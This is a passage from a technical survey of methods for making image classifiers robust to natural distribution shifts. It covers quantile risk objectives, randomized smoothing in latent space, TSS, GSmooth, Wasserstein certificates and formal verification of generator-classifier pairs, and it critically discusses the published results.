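Suppose one classifier has risks of 0.2 and 0.6 at two hospitals and another has 0.5 at both. At α = 0.5, the first has the lower estimated risk quantile, 0.4 against 0.5. At α = 0.99, its quantile rises to about 1.06 while the second's stays at 0.5, so the second is better. A high α therefore pushes training towards equal risk across domains. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, for linear models under certain conditions, their method recovers the true causal relation as α approaches 1. On the hard domain of ColoredMNIST, it scored 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits.

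They also tested the method on iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the loss on the test cameras.

| Loss on test cameras | ERM | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.31 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 90% quantile | 2.73 | 2.15 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| Worst camera | 5.25 | 4.11 | 4.48 | 3.55 |

Every α of 0.5 or higher in the table improves on ERM in every row, and the highest α gives the best result on the worst camera. Only about five cameras lie beyond the 90% quantile, so small differences between the columns mean little.

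A second test, on molecules, had over 43,000 test domains. The worst domain's risk fell from 16.04 with ERM to 7.16 with α = 0.99, while the mean risk hardly changed. These domains have fewer than four samples on average, so a domain's measured risk is largely noise. The published comparison with other methods on this dataset is unusable because the quantiles for IRM and GroupDRO exactly repeat those from iWildCam, evidently by mistake.

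α is a probability of success only if training and test domains are random draws from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues suggest collecting data to suit this assumption, for instance by training on 100 randomly sampled US hospitals before deploying the system in all of them nationwide. They concede that real domains are rarely independent. Even a sample of 100 hospitals gives little information about the 99% quantile, since only about one of them would lie beyond it.

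### When nobody knows how often each condition occurs

What counts as "most perturbations" depends on the distribution they are drawn from, and uniform noise is chosen by convention, not measured. Using a generator to produce the perturbations leaves the same problem. In the coloured-digit experiments of Gowal and colleagues, one generator produced red 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that failed on every green digit would still have passed a test of robustness to 99% of that generator's outputs.

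*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as the lowest probability of a correct label over a set of perturbation distributions, which requires choosing a set rather than a single distribution. The result lies between worst-case robustness and robustness under any one distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution, the measure becomes worst-case robustness, because one of the distributions can put all its weight on the worst perturbation.

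One method searches over mixtures of normal distributions, using a small network to adjust the mixture so that it harms the classifier as much as possible. The noise starts at low resolution and is then enlarged to image size. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255, the average probability of a correct label was 97.2% under uniform noise and 76.3% under the mixture this search found. Under a strong attack, accuracy was zero. These figures count only images that the ResNet-18 classifies correctly without noise.

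The search can miss more harmful distributions, as Wang and colleagues' results show, although they call the estimate conservative. A mixture that adapts to each image should lower the probability of a correct label at least as much as a fixed one, but the probability was 84.2% when the mixture depended on the image and 73.3% when it was fixed. It was 64.9% when the mixture depended on the label. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on the quantity they define. They use the method to evaluate a finished classifier and do not train against it.

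### When worst-case training is worth its cost

Robustness to most perturbations gives no protection against an adversary, who can look for the few that cause errors. In the CIFAR-10 table, the network that withstood 99% of perturbations on 88.6% of images had an accuracy of 0.7% under PGD, slightly below that of standard training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that training on random perturbations leaves worst-case robustness near zero, and that methods based on CVaR have struggled to keep worst-case robustness competitive. Worst-case training is appropriate if someone can choose z, for instance by picking the lighting in which a camera records them.

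A tolerance of 1% can hide a serious failure even when the shift is not adversarial, as with weather. The tolerance applies to each image separately, and the ignored conditions may be the same for all of them. Suppose a classifier fails on every sign in the thickest 1% of fog. Each image then passes the 99% test, but the car misreads every sign on the foggiest days of the year. A quantile objective over domains misses the same failure if it ignores the foggiest domains, whereas worst-case training at least counts it.

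Adversarial training may also have fewer drawbacks than its reputation suggests. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for probabilistic robustness, finds that adversarial training in most cases beats them on both probabilistic and worst-case robustness, with little or no added drawback. This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 table. One possible reason is that the table's last column also counts ordinary mistakes, which the adversarially trained network makes more often. Its predictions are steadier, however. It keeps 98% of its clean accuracy under the 99% test, while the probabilistically robust network keeps 94%.

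Adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy less with a perturbation model than with a norm ball, as Wong and Kolter found on CIFAR-10, although it still lowered accuracy somewhat on their lighting data. The larger risk is that the search finds codes for which G no longer produces a valid image.

The choice therefore depends on how many controls G has and how reliable its outputs are. With two or three reliable controls, such as an angle and a shift, developers can search the whole set, and a 1% tolerance would save them little work. With hundreds of learned coordinates, some of which may yield nonsense, ignoring the highest losses is more attractive. CVaR does not ignore them, so developers would need a different algorithm.

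## Certificates from randomized smoothing, for one image and for a shifted population

Randomized smoothing can prove that a prediction will hold under every modelled condition, which none of the training objectives above does. When the noise is added to z instead of the pixels, the certificate is a radius in z. The meaning of that radius is less clear when the classifier receives a photograph taken in fog rather than a clear photograph plus a code for fog.

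### Adding noise to the latent code

Wong and Kolter make one change to the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues. They draw codes z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, pass each code through the generator, and let the base classifier f vote on the images G(x, z). If f gives label A to a share p_A of these images, A also wins the vote when the codes scatter around any other centre u with

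‖u‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Wong and Kolter train f with the same noise in z and use 10,000 codes per image to compute the certificate, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certified radius is at most about 3.2σ, reached when the images decoded from all 10,000 codes get the same label. They chose three noise levels that set this maximum to 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the radii that contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the encoded CIFAR10-C corruptions. The last three columns show certified accuracy, and all results are percentages.

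| Noise σ | Clean | 12 corruptions | Held-out corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

At the two lower noise levels, accuracy on the 12 corruptions is about 2 points higher than with adversarial training on the same learned set, but accuracy on held-out corruptions is about 6 points lower. The 86.7% at radius 2.7 may be a copying error, because it equals the clean accuracy in the same row. If it is right, every correctly classified image has a radius of at least 2.7, but more than half of these radii are below 3.9.

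Since snow, frost and fog lie beyond radius 3.9 in the latent space, the certificates give little assurance about weather.

Wong and Kolter suspect that the noise needed for a radius of 10.2 is too large for the generator. They estimate that a noisy code typically has length about 23, which is right for σ = 1 in a latent space of about 500 dimensions. But at σ = 3.19 the typical length is about 70, far outside the ball of radius 28 that defines the learned set. Nearly all the votes behind the last row of the table are therefore on images outside the learned set.

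For any high-dimensional code, the noise used in smoothing is typically longer than the radius it certifies. With 10,000 sampled codes, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, while noise in k dimensions has a typical length of σ√k. Typical noise therefore stays within the radius only if k is about 10 or less. In 500 dimensions, it is at least seven times as long as the radius.

For lighting, Wong and Kolter use σ = 6.90 in 256 dimensions. This gives codes a typical length of 110, while the learned set has a radius of 17. Under ordinary lighting changes, the smoothed classifier labels 30.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training. At radius 7.35, which covers half of the encoded lighting changes, it certifies the correct label for 12.4% of pixels.

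### When the input has already changed

Pixel smoothing works on an image that someone has already altered because additions combine:

(x + u) + noise = x + (u + noise)

Adding u to the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and the theorem covers such a move. The standard guarantee is accordingly one for additive perturbations, as *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security measure, also describes it. Latent smoothing needs the corresponding property of the generator:

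G(G(x, u), v) = G(x, u + v)

The certificate covers the images G(x, u + v), which the generator makes from the original image x. When the classifier is deployed, the camera supplies G(x, u), and the classifier applies random codes v to that image, which gives G(G(x, u), v). If these images differ from G(x, u + v), a proof about one set does not carry over to the other. The certified procedure itself cannot be run on a foggy day, because it starts from the clear photograph x.

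Wong and Kolter's generator is not trained to compose in this way. In training for CIFAR10-C, its input is always the clean photograph, so a corrupted input is outside G's training distribution. The prior's mean and standard deviation also depend on the input, so the same z can correspond to different raw codes at x and at G(x, u).

Many natural changes could not satisfy the property even with a perfect generator. The ball of codes contains −u whenever it contains u, so the generator must be able to recover G(x, 0) from G(x, u) by setting v = −u. If pixel intensity is capped at 1, brightening a pixel of intensity 0.8 by 0.5 gives 1, and darkening the result by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. Heavy snow hides parts of the scene completely, so no generator can restore them exactly.

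The lighting model is more hopeful. Wong and Kolter trained it on random pairs of photographs of the same scene, so a relit photograph resembles its training inputs. Its code may well specify the new lighting itself rather than a change from the old lighting. If so, an ideal generator would satisfy G(G(x, u), v) = G(x, v), since relighting a room again would leave no trace of the first relighting. The vote would then be the same whatever the original lighting, with no limit on the radius. But this guarantee would come from the ideal generator rather than the smoothing theorem, and a trained generator only approximates that ideal.

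The latent certificate proves that, for every condition u within the radius, the base classifier f gives label A to more than half of the images that G makes from x with codes scattered around u. However, f may still fail at u itself. If Wong and Kolter fed the corrupted images to the generator, as their pseudocode implies, then the 92.5% accuracy in the first row of the table shows that the vote is usually correct on those images.

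### TSS: transformations that compose and those that do not

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, sort known image transformations by this same property. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable, and its parameters simply add if they measure the squared radius of the blur, so blurs of 4 and 5 make a blur of 9. A change of contrast and brightness, which turns x into e^k · (x + b), is also resolvable but combines less simply:

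(k1, b1) followed by (k2, b2) gives (k1 + k2, b1 + e^(−k1) · b2)

If the first step doubles the contrast, the second change in brightness counts only half as much. The certificate still holds once corrected for this. Unlike a real camera, the formula does not cut values off at white, and doing so would break the property.

The noise distribution can also be chosen to suit the transformation. Blur parameters are always positive, so Li and colleagues use exponential noise for blur, which gives a larger certified radius than normal noise at the same confidence.

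Rotation does not compose exactly on a grid of pixels. Each rotation interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so two rotations by 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues go back to adding noise to the pixels:

1. They rotate the test image to each of a series of closely spaced angles, 556 of them in one CIFAR-10 set-up.
2. At each angle, they use pixel smoothing to find an l2 radius within which the prediction holds.
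3. They compute an upper limit on the l2 distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of the images from step 1. If this limit is below the smallest radius from step 2, the prediction holds at every angle.

For the third step, they sample 200 further angles in each gap and add a bound on how much the image can change between sampled angles. This needs no extra runs of the classifier. The certificate applies to images that have already been rotated, because the classifier adds pixel noise to whatever image it receives, as the proof assumes.

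The table compares the certified accuracy of TSS with the accuracy of an undefended network under the stronger attacks in the paper. Each figure is a percentage of 500 test images.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, undefended under attack | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, undefended under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% | 82.4 | 9.6 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
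| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8 | 51.2 | 26.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness and contrast changes, the certificates guarantee much higher accuracy than an undefended network achieves under attack. For scaling on ImageNet, however, the smoothed classifier scored 36.4% under the same attacks, 13 points lower than the undefended network, although a better attack might lower the undefended network's score.

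Li and colleagues' method for rotation could also work for a learned G with one or two controls, given a bound on how fast G's output changes with z. It would avoid the composition problem, but the grid grows quickly with the number of controls. At ten values per control, two controls need 100 images, and the eight controls in Robey and colleagues' larger models need 100 million.

### GSmooth: putting a price on failures to compose

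Zoom blur and pixelation neither compose nor have a convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, certify such transformations by training a network to imitate them, in the form

G(x, z) = H( A · z + b + F(x) )

Here F encodes the image, A · z + b encodes the parameter, and H turns their sum into the transformed image. The smoothed classifier adds noise of standard deviation σ1 to z and a second noise, of standard deviation σ2, to the sum inside the network. The certified radius is

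R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / (2M)

M = max over u of √( 1/σ1² + m(u)²/σ2² )

where p_B is the probability of the runner-up label. The quantity m(u) measures how far the transformation is from composing. It compares A with the rate at which F(G(x, u)), the encoding of the already transformed image, changes with u. If the two match everywhere, m is zero, parameters add, and the formula gives the ordinary smoothing radius. With σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.25 and m = 1, M rises from 2 to about 4.5, so the radius shrinks by more than half.

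On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues report that GSmooth achieves certified accuracies of 39.7% for rotational blur, 25.0% for defocus blur, 44.6% for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation. None of the earlier methods they compared could certify any of these. Under attack, an undefended network scored 33.1% for rotational blur, 16.6% for defocus blur and 38.2% for pixelation. GSmooth's true gains on these three are at least the 7 to 8 points reported, because its certified accuracy is a lower bound and the undefended network's accuracy under attack is an upper bound. TSS is still 5 points better than GSmooth on rotation by up to 10 degrees, for which it has a specially derived bound.

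The radius R applies to the network's imitation of the transformation, but a further theorem gives a radius for the real one. If the network's output is always within an l2 distance e of the truly transformed image, and e is small enough, the radius for the real transformation is at least R · (1 − C · e), where C depends on the slopes of the network's layers. Hao and colleagues apply this correction to their results. The guarantee is strict only if e and M are true maxima, and tests on sample images can underestimate either.

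Pixelation is a computer program, so the researchers can at least test their imitation of it on as many images as they like, which nobody can do for real snow. The paper's opening illustration shows snow, but the certified results do not include any weather. The required accuracy is also well beyond what current learned models achieve. Wong and Kolter's generator for CIFAR10-C has a typical l2 error of about 3.9, which would leave a positive radius only if C were below about 0.26.

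### Smoothing since 2025

One established approach to pixel smoothing removes the noise with a diffusion model before the image reaches the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al. (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the diffusion model misjudges the noise and so produces images unlike those the classifier learned from. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns that cause the most harmful mistakes, and reached state-of-the-art certified accuracy for l2 balls on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The "covariate shift" in their title refers to this error of the diffusion model, not to a natural change. Their larger pixel radii could still help with rotation and scaling, where TSS relies on pixel smoothing.

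*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses latent smoothing with σ between 0.01 and 0.30 on images produced by the generator. Each of these images comes with its own latent code, and the noise adds to any change in that code, so composition is not a problem. A real photograph would first need an encoder, and the certificate would not cover the encoder's errors. On a set of bird photographs, a standard classifier generally had larger certified radii than one that predicts through named concepts.

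*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies a radar image by running a classifier on synthesized views of it and taking a vote. This method withstood attacks substantially better than randomized smoothing with the same number of classifier runs, though the result is accuracy under attack rather than a certificate.

### Guarantees for a shifted population

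The certificates so far allow every image to change by up to the same radius. Kumar and colleagues instead limit the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between original and shifted images when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. They define the distance between two images as the size of the smallest parameter that turns one into the other, or as infinite if no parameter does so or the labels differ. For a colour shift, the parameter consists of three exponents. The shift multiplies red, green and blue by two raised to their respective exponents, then rescales the image. If nine images in ten stay the same and the tenth has a red exponent of 1 and the other two exponents at 0, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1.

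Their classifier transforms each input with one random parameter and classifies the result, without a vote. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy on any population within distance ε of the original is lower by at most

ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 · σ) ) = 2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1

For a shift of half the noise level, ε = σ/2, accuracy can fall by at most 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 2 · 0.5987 − 1, or 19.7 percentage points. A randomized classifier with 90% accuracy on the original population therefore keeps at least 70.3% on the shifted one. The bound rises to 38.3 points at ε = σ and 68.3 points at ε = 2σ.

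The proof starts with a single image that moves by a distance d. If parameters add, the move shifts the noise distribution by d. This shift changes the probability of any event, including a correct classification, by at most ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1. The average drop in accuracy over the population is therefore at most the average of ψ(d). Because ψ is concave for d ≥ 0, that average is at most ψ of the average distance.

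This last step makes the bound loose for rare, large changes. Suppose one image in ten moves by 5σ and the rest don't move. The average distance is σ/2, so the formula allows a loss of 19.7 points, although only 10% of the images have changed. Averaging ψ(d) directly gives 9.9 points. Direct averaging also gives a useful bound when the Wasserstein distance is infinite. If 2% of the images have changed in a way the transformation cannot produce, they add at most 2 points to the loss.

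Kumar and colleagues' method requires the same composition property as latent smoothing. They prove this property for shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation, but leave weather, and learned distances in general, to future work.

Their most striking results use noise that hides the shift completely. If the classifier rotates all hues by a random angle from the full circle, the result has the same distribution whatever hue shift came before. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, the classifier can keep one random colour channel, rescale its maximum to 1 and set the others to zero, which cancels any earlier scaling of the channels. This gives 87.1%, also for shifts of any size. One of their experiments with Gaussian noise has nearly the same effect, because it uses σ = 10 for the exponents and so often makes one channel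 hundreds of times brighter than the others.

Certifying a whole population is also much faster than certifying its images one by one. It took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples in total, roughly the computation that ordinary smoothing uses for a single image.

### Distributionally robust training

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a guarantee for the network itself, with no random noise at test time. Their method trains on

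minimize over w: E over (x, y) of [ max over x' of ( loss(h(x'), y) − γ · ‖x' − x‖² ) ]

The search for a high-loss image x' can go any distance from x, but the objective subtracts γ · ‖x' − x‖² from the loss. Let V be the value of this objective for the trained network. For any original x and shifted x', the loss on x' is at most the maximum in the square brackets plus γ · ‖x' − x‖². Averaging over the population shows that, apart from sampling error, the network's expected loss is at most V + γρ under any shift with an average squared distance of at most ρ.

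The bound is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. A high enough γ makes the maximum easy to find, because the penalty then outweighs the curvature of the loss, but it also increases γρ. Kumar and colleagues object that such guarantees require a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and that this limit becomes extremely large for deep networks.

Measuring shifts by pixel distance can also make the bound too loose to be useful. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 moves it a squared l2 distance of about 123. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound on the loss after this shift exceeds 12, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

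The inequality would also hold with G(x, z) in place of x' and ‖z‖² in place of the pixel distance. It would then bound the loss on any population that G can produce with a limited average ‖z‖². G would not have to compose, because the network classifies each image as it arrives. The remaining obstacle is finding the true maximum over z, which a gradient search in hundreds of dimensions can easily miss.

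Later work extends this kind of guarantee. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves a high-probability bound on adversarial loss that also accounts for the error from training on a finite sample. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) bounds how a model's risk varies across a network of data holders when the whole network shifts. Its bounds held in experiments with affine changes to the data.

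### How large is a real shift?

A guarantee for shifts up to ε is useful only if the real shift is known to be at most ε. Comparing a set of photographs taken before deployment with a set taken afterwards cannot establish this. The two sets show different scenes, and no colour shift turns one street into another, so the distance between them, as Kumar and colleagues define it, is infinite.

Summary statistics give a lower limit on the size of a shift, but the certificate needs an upper limit. If the model's single control adds brightness and the average brightness has risen by 0.2, the images have moved by at least 0.2 on average. They may have moved much further, because increases in some images and decreases in others cancel in the average.

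Photographs of the same scenes before and after the change, as in the Multi-Illumination dataset, can provide an upper limit on the shift for those scenes. The limit is the average size of the smallest parameter that connects each pair. It applies to later use only if future conditions resemble the photographed ones, and a few days of extreme weather could raise the true average well above the estimate.

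Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, compute the smallest shift that raises a model's risk to a level the user has set, rather than estimating the actual shift. The user then judges whether a shift of that size is plausible. Kumar and colleagues' formula can be used for a crude version of this calculation, which guarantees a loss of at most 5 points if the shift stays below about 0.125σ.

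Blanchet and colleagues' measure also accounts for changes in how often each kind of example occurs, which a perturbation model cannot represent. They applied it to predictions of income, health insurance and COVID-19 mortality. For neural networks, calculating the measure requires a difficult maximization, and a search that falls short of the maximum makes the model look more stable than it is.

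Another approach is to test the new data before relying on a guarantee. The algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) checks whether the moments of the test samples (averages of products of their coordinates) are close to those of a reference distribution, and the guarantee depends on that match. For 32 by 32 colour images, there are about 4.7 million second-order moments alone, so this check is far more practical for a handful of measured conditions than for raw pixels.

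## Certificates from formal verification of the generator and classifier together

Unlike randomized smoothing, formal verification analyses the trained classifier itself, and its proofs do not depend on random samples. Given a set of inputs, a verifier either proves that the prediction is correct for all of them, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. The set must be described by formulas, which are easy to write for a norm ball but hard to write for fog.

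### Transformations with a formula

When a camera moves or a picture rotates, each pixel value depends on one or two parameters through a known formula. The simplest way to verify a range of parameters is to compute the lowest and highest value of each pixel, then check every image within those limits. MetaRoom, a benchmark from the verification competition VNN-COMP, does this for a camera in an indoor scene. One number describes the movement, but the limits define a box with 5,376 dimensions, and almost every image in the box is one that no camera position could produce. This may be why the benchmark uses tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted six. The six counterexamples may be images that no camera could take.

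In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović and colleagues (2019) bound each pixel by linear functions of the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of a rotation or the factor of a scaling. If a larger angle brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour, these bounds preserve that link, whereas a separate fixed range for each pixel would allow both to brighten. Mohapatra and colleagues write semantic changes, such as shifts in colour or lighting, as extra layers in front of the classifier, so the verifier searches over the parameters of the change instead of the pixels.

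A generative network can also serve as the extra layers. Mirman and colleagues (2021) used one to certify classifiers along a continuous path between two images. Katz and colleagues joined a generator of camera images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. But according to Wu and colleagues, this earlier work assumed that both networks were piecewise linear, and most image generators are not.

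### Why the last layer of a generator is an obstacle

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu and colleagues join a conditional VAE of Wong and Kolter's type to a classifier h. They treat the two as a single network, hold the image x fixed, and try to prove that

h(G(x, z)) gives the correct label for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ eps

The proof applies to the classifier as deployed, so G doesn't need the composition property that latent smoothing requires. If a real foggy photograph is one of the images G(x, z), the proof covers it. But as with latent smoothing, computing a certificate requires the clear picture x, so verification can only show the share of test scenes in which the classifier withstands the modelled fog.

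Most hidden units in these networks are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values alone. A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases, one for negative and one for positive inputs, and the unit is linear in each. Image generators usually end with a different function, the sigmoid:

s(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the range of a pixel intensity. Because it is curved, it can't be divided into a finite number of exactly linear pieces. Each pixel value has its own sigmoid, so an MNIST digit needs 784 and a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072.

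Earlier verifiers enclosed each sigmoid between straight lines and tried to prove the property for everything inside the enclosure. If the proof failed, they could not tighten the enclosure and try again.

### Refining the bounds after a false counterexample

Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only where it causes trouble, a strategy that computer scientists call counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

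1. They compute limits on the input of each sigmoid and enclose the curve between two straight lines. The enclosure contains every true output and also some false ones.
2. They ask Marabou, an existing verifier, whether any z in the ball can change the label when the sigmoids may take any value in their enclosures. If none can, the label is proved for the true network too.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true value of the curve. If all of them match, the classifier really does fail on an image that G can produce.
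4. If some outputs are false, they add bounds to those sigmoids. Each bound consists of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at the input where the error occurred. They then return to step 2.

When a sigmoid's input ranges from 0 to 4, its output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. The straight line between those endpoints runs below the curve, so it can serve as the lower bound. At an input of 2, this bound allows an output as low as 0.741, but the true output is s(2) = 0.881. If Marabou finds a counterexample that uses 0.741, the counterexample contains a pixel darker than G would make it.

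The new lower bound rises from 0.5 at input 0 to 0.881 at input 2, then to 0.982 at input 4, which rules out the false counterexample. The bound also improves at other inputs, such as 1, where the lowest permitted output rises from 0.620 to 0.690 and the true value is 0.731. If Marabou then finds a counterexample with an output of 0.70 at input 1, another refinement follows.

Every refinement keeps the true curve inside the enclosure, so a proof is valid however many rounds it takes. Each round excludes at least the last false counterexample, but the process is not guaranteed to end within any given time. To limit the work, the algorithm adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles that limit in each later round.

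### How large a radius the verifier can prove

The main experiment uses sheared MNIST digits and foggy CIFAR-10 images. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, Wu and colleagues raised the radius in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer determine within 20 minutes whether the classification stayed correct. They compared three verifiers. The first used only the straight lines, the second also split the ReLUs into cases, and the third added the sigmoid refinement. The table gives the mean certified radius for the smallest and largest pairs of networks.

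| Generator and classifier | Lines only | Lines and case splitting | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear, smallest pair | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST shear, largest pair | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, smallest pair | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, largest pair | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Refinement gives the largest mean radius for all ten pairs in the paper, but it adds only 5 to 13% to the radius from case splitting. Case splitting contributes more, for example 34% on the smallest MNIST pair. Refinement also takes longer. On that pair, it raised the average time to prove the largest certified radius from 8 to 84 seconds.

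Waiting for a counterexample before refining the bounds seems worthwhile. When Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid two-piece bounds from the start, the mean radius on the smallest MNIST pair was 0.137, slightly less than with no extra bounds. Three-piece bounds gave the same result. Handling the additional cases took more time than the tighter bounds saved.

The method helps more when the classifier itself uses sigmoids, probably because errors in the enclosures then build up from layer to layer. On a nine-layer MNIST classifier of this kind, with norm-bounded perturbations and a tighter initial enclosure, refinement raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96. On three other classifiers, the gains were 7 to 13 images.

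Wu and colleagues then tested ten shifts at fixed radii. The table shows how many images out of 100 were certified for classifiers trained with ERM.

| Shift | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
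| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Changes in brightness, contrast and blur remain certifiable for most images at a radius of 0.5, whereas geometric changes and fog do not. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to find the shifts to which a classifier is most vulnerable. However, the table counts only proofs, and an image without one may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. The same radius can also represent a larger change under one generator than under another.

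### How much of the shift these radii cover

The latent code z has eight coordinates, according to the paper's appendix. Under the prior, each coordinate has a standard normal distribution, so the probability that a random code falls within a given radius is easy to compute. Wu and colleagues do not specify which norm defines the radius. Their verification method requires linear constraints on the inputs, which suggests a box that limits each coordinate separately, but the table gives the probability for both a box and a Euclidean ball.

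| Radius | l2 ball | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 in 100 billion | 2 in a billion |
| 0.2 | 7 in a billion | 4 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 9 in a million | 5 in 10,000 |

The share of the distribution that an l2 ball holds depends heavily on the number of coordinates. With only two, a ball of radius 0.5 would hold 11.8% of the distribution. With eight, a ball would need a radius of about 2.7 to hold half of it, which is more than five times the largest radius in the experiments.

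These probabilities may make the certificates look weaker than they are. Shear varies only in strength, so a generator could use one coordinate for it and ignore the other seven. The relevant figure would then be the probability that one coordinate lies within the radius, which is 8% at 0.1, 16% at 0.2 and 38% at 0.5.

Even in that favourable case, the certified range is narrow. In training, shear strength varied evenly between 0.2 and 1.0. If z = 0 stands for the middle of that range, a radius of 0.1 covers strengths from about 0.57 to 0.63. A certificate at this radius therefore means that the classifier recognizes a digit at a moderate shear and at very similar ones. It need not cover the original upright digit, because the set is centred on the average perturbation.

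Wong and Kolter chose their radius so that the set would contain every encoded image in a validation set. Wu and colleagues instead used radii their verifier could handle, and they do not report how many real sheared or foggy images have codes within them. Without that figure, a developer can infer little about how the classifier will perform in fog from the 84 images certified under fog at radius 0.1.

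### Certified robustness by training method

Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier to be robust to shear. One of them, MDA, trains on the generator's outputs. The last two columns show the percentage of 500 correctly classified images that they could certify, and the other columns show percentage accuracy.

| Training | Original digits | Generated digits | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
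|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| IRM | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| PGD | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| MDA | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

MDA clearly outperforms the other methods on both generated digits and certificates, and loses less than a point of accuracy on the original digits. This supports the case for training on a model of the expected shift, although MDA presumably trained on images from the same generator that defined the test. The table's "MDA" label is misleading because the appendix describes ten steps of gradient ascent within a radius of 1.0, which matches Robey and colleagues' gradient-based MAT rather than the random sampling they call MDA.

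IRM and PGD have almost the same accuracy on generated digits, but at radius 0.1 PGD has twice as many certificates. Wu and colleagues conclude that the IRM classifier is much less robust and that accuracy is a poor substitute for verification. The figures don't prove that IRM is much less robust. It has slightly more certificates than PGD at 0.05 and then drops by 54 points, to well below ERM. Such a sudden drop could mean either that the classifier starts to fail or that its bounds become too loose for the verifier to finish in time. The number of real counterexamples for each classifier would show which explanation is right.

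None of the four methods trains the classifier to be easy to verify. Doing so might extend the certified radii considerably, since Gowal and colleagues found that training on interval bounds made them much tighter in norm balls.

### Proofs about generated images

A verified label holds for the images that G produces, which may differ from real photographs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and compare it to the gap between specification and reality that verification engineers face in any field. They argue that a failed proof is still informative, because a person can look at any counterexample the verifier finds. A readable digit with the wrong label suggests a fault in the classifier, while an unreadable digit suggests a fault in the generator, which may need more training data of that kind. They envision people repeatedly checking the generator and the counterexamples, correcting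 any faults, and verifying again.

A failed verification can produce a counterexample image to inspect, but a successful proof does not. A generator that barely changes its input would make nearly every classifier easy to certify, and no counterexample would reveal the problem. The generator therefore needs a separate check, such as measuring how closely it can reproduce real shifted images within the certified radius. Wu and colleagues show sample images from their generators but don't report such a measurement.

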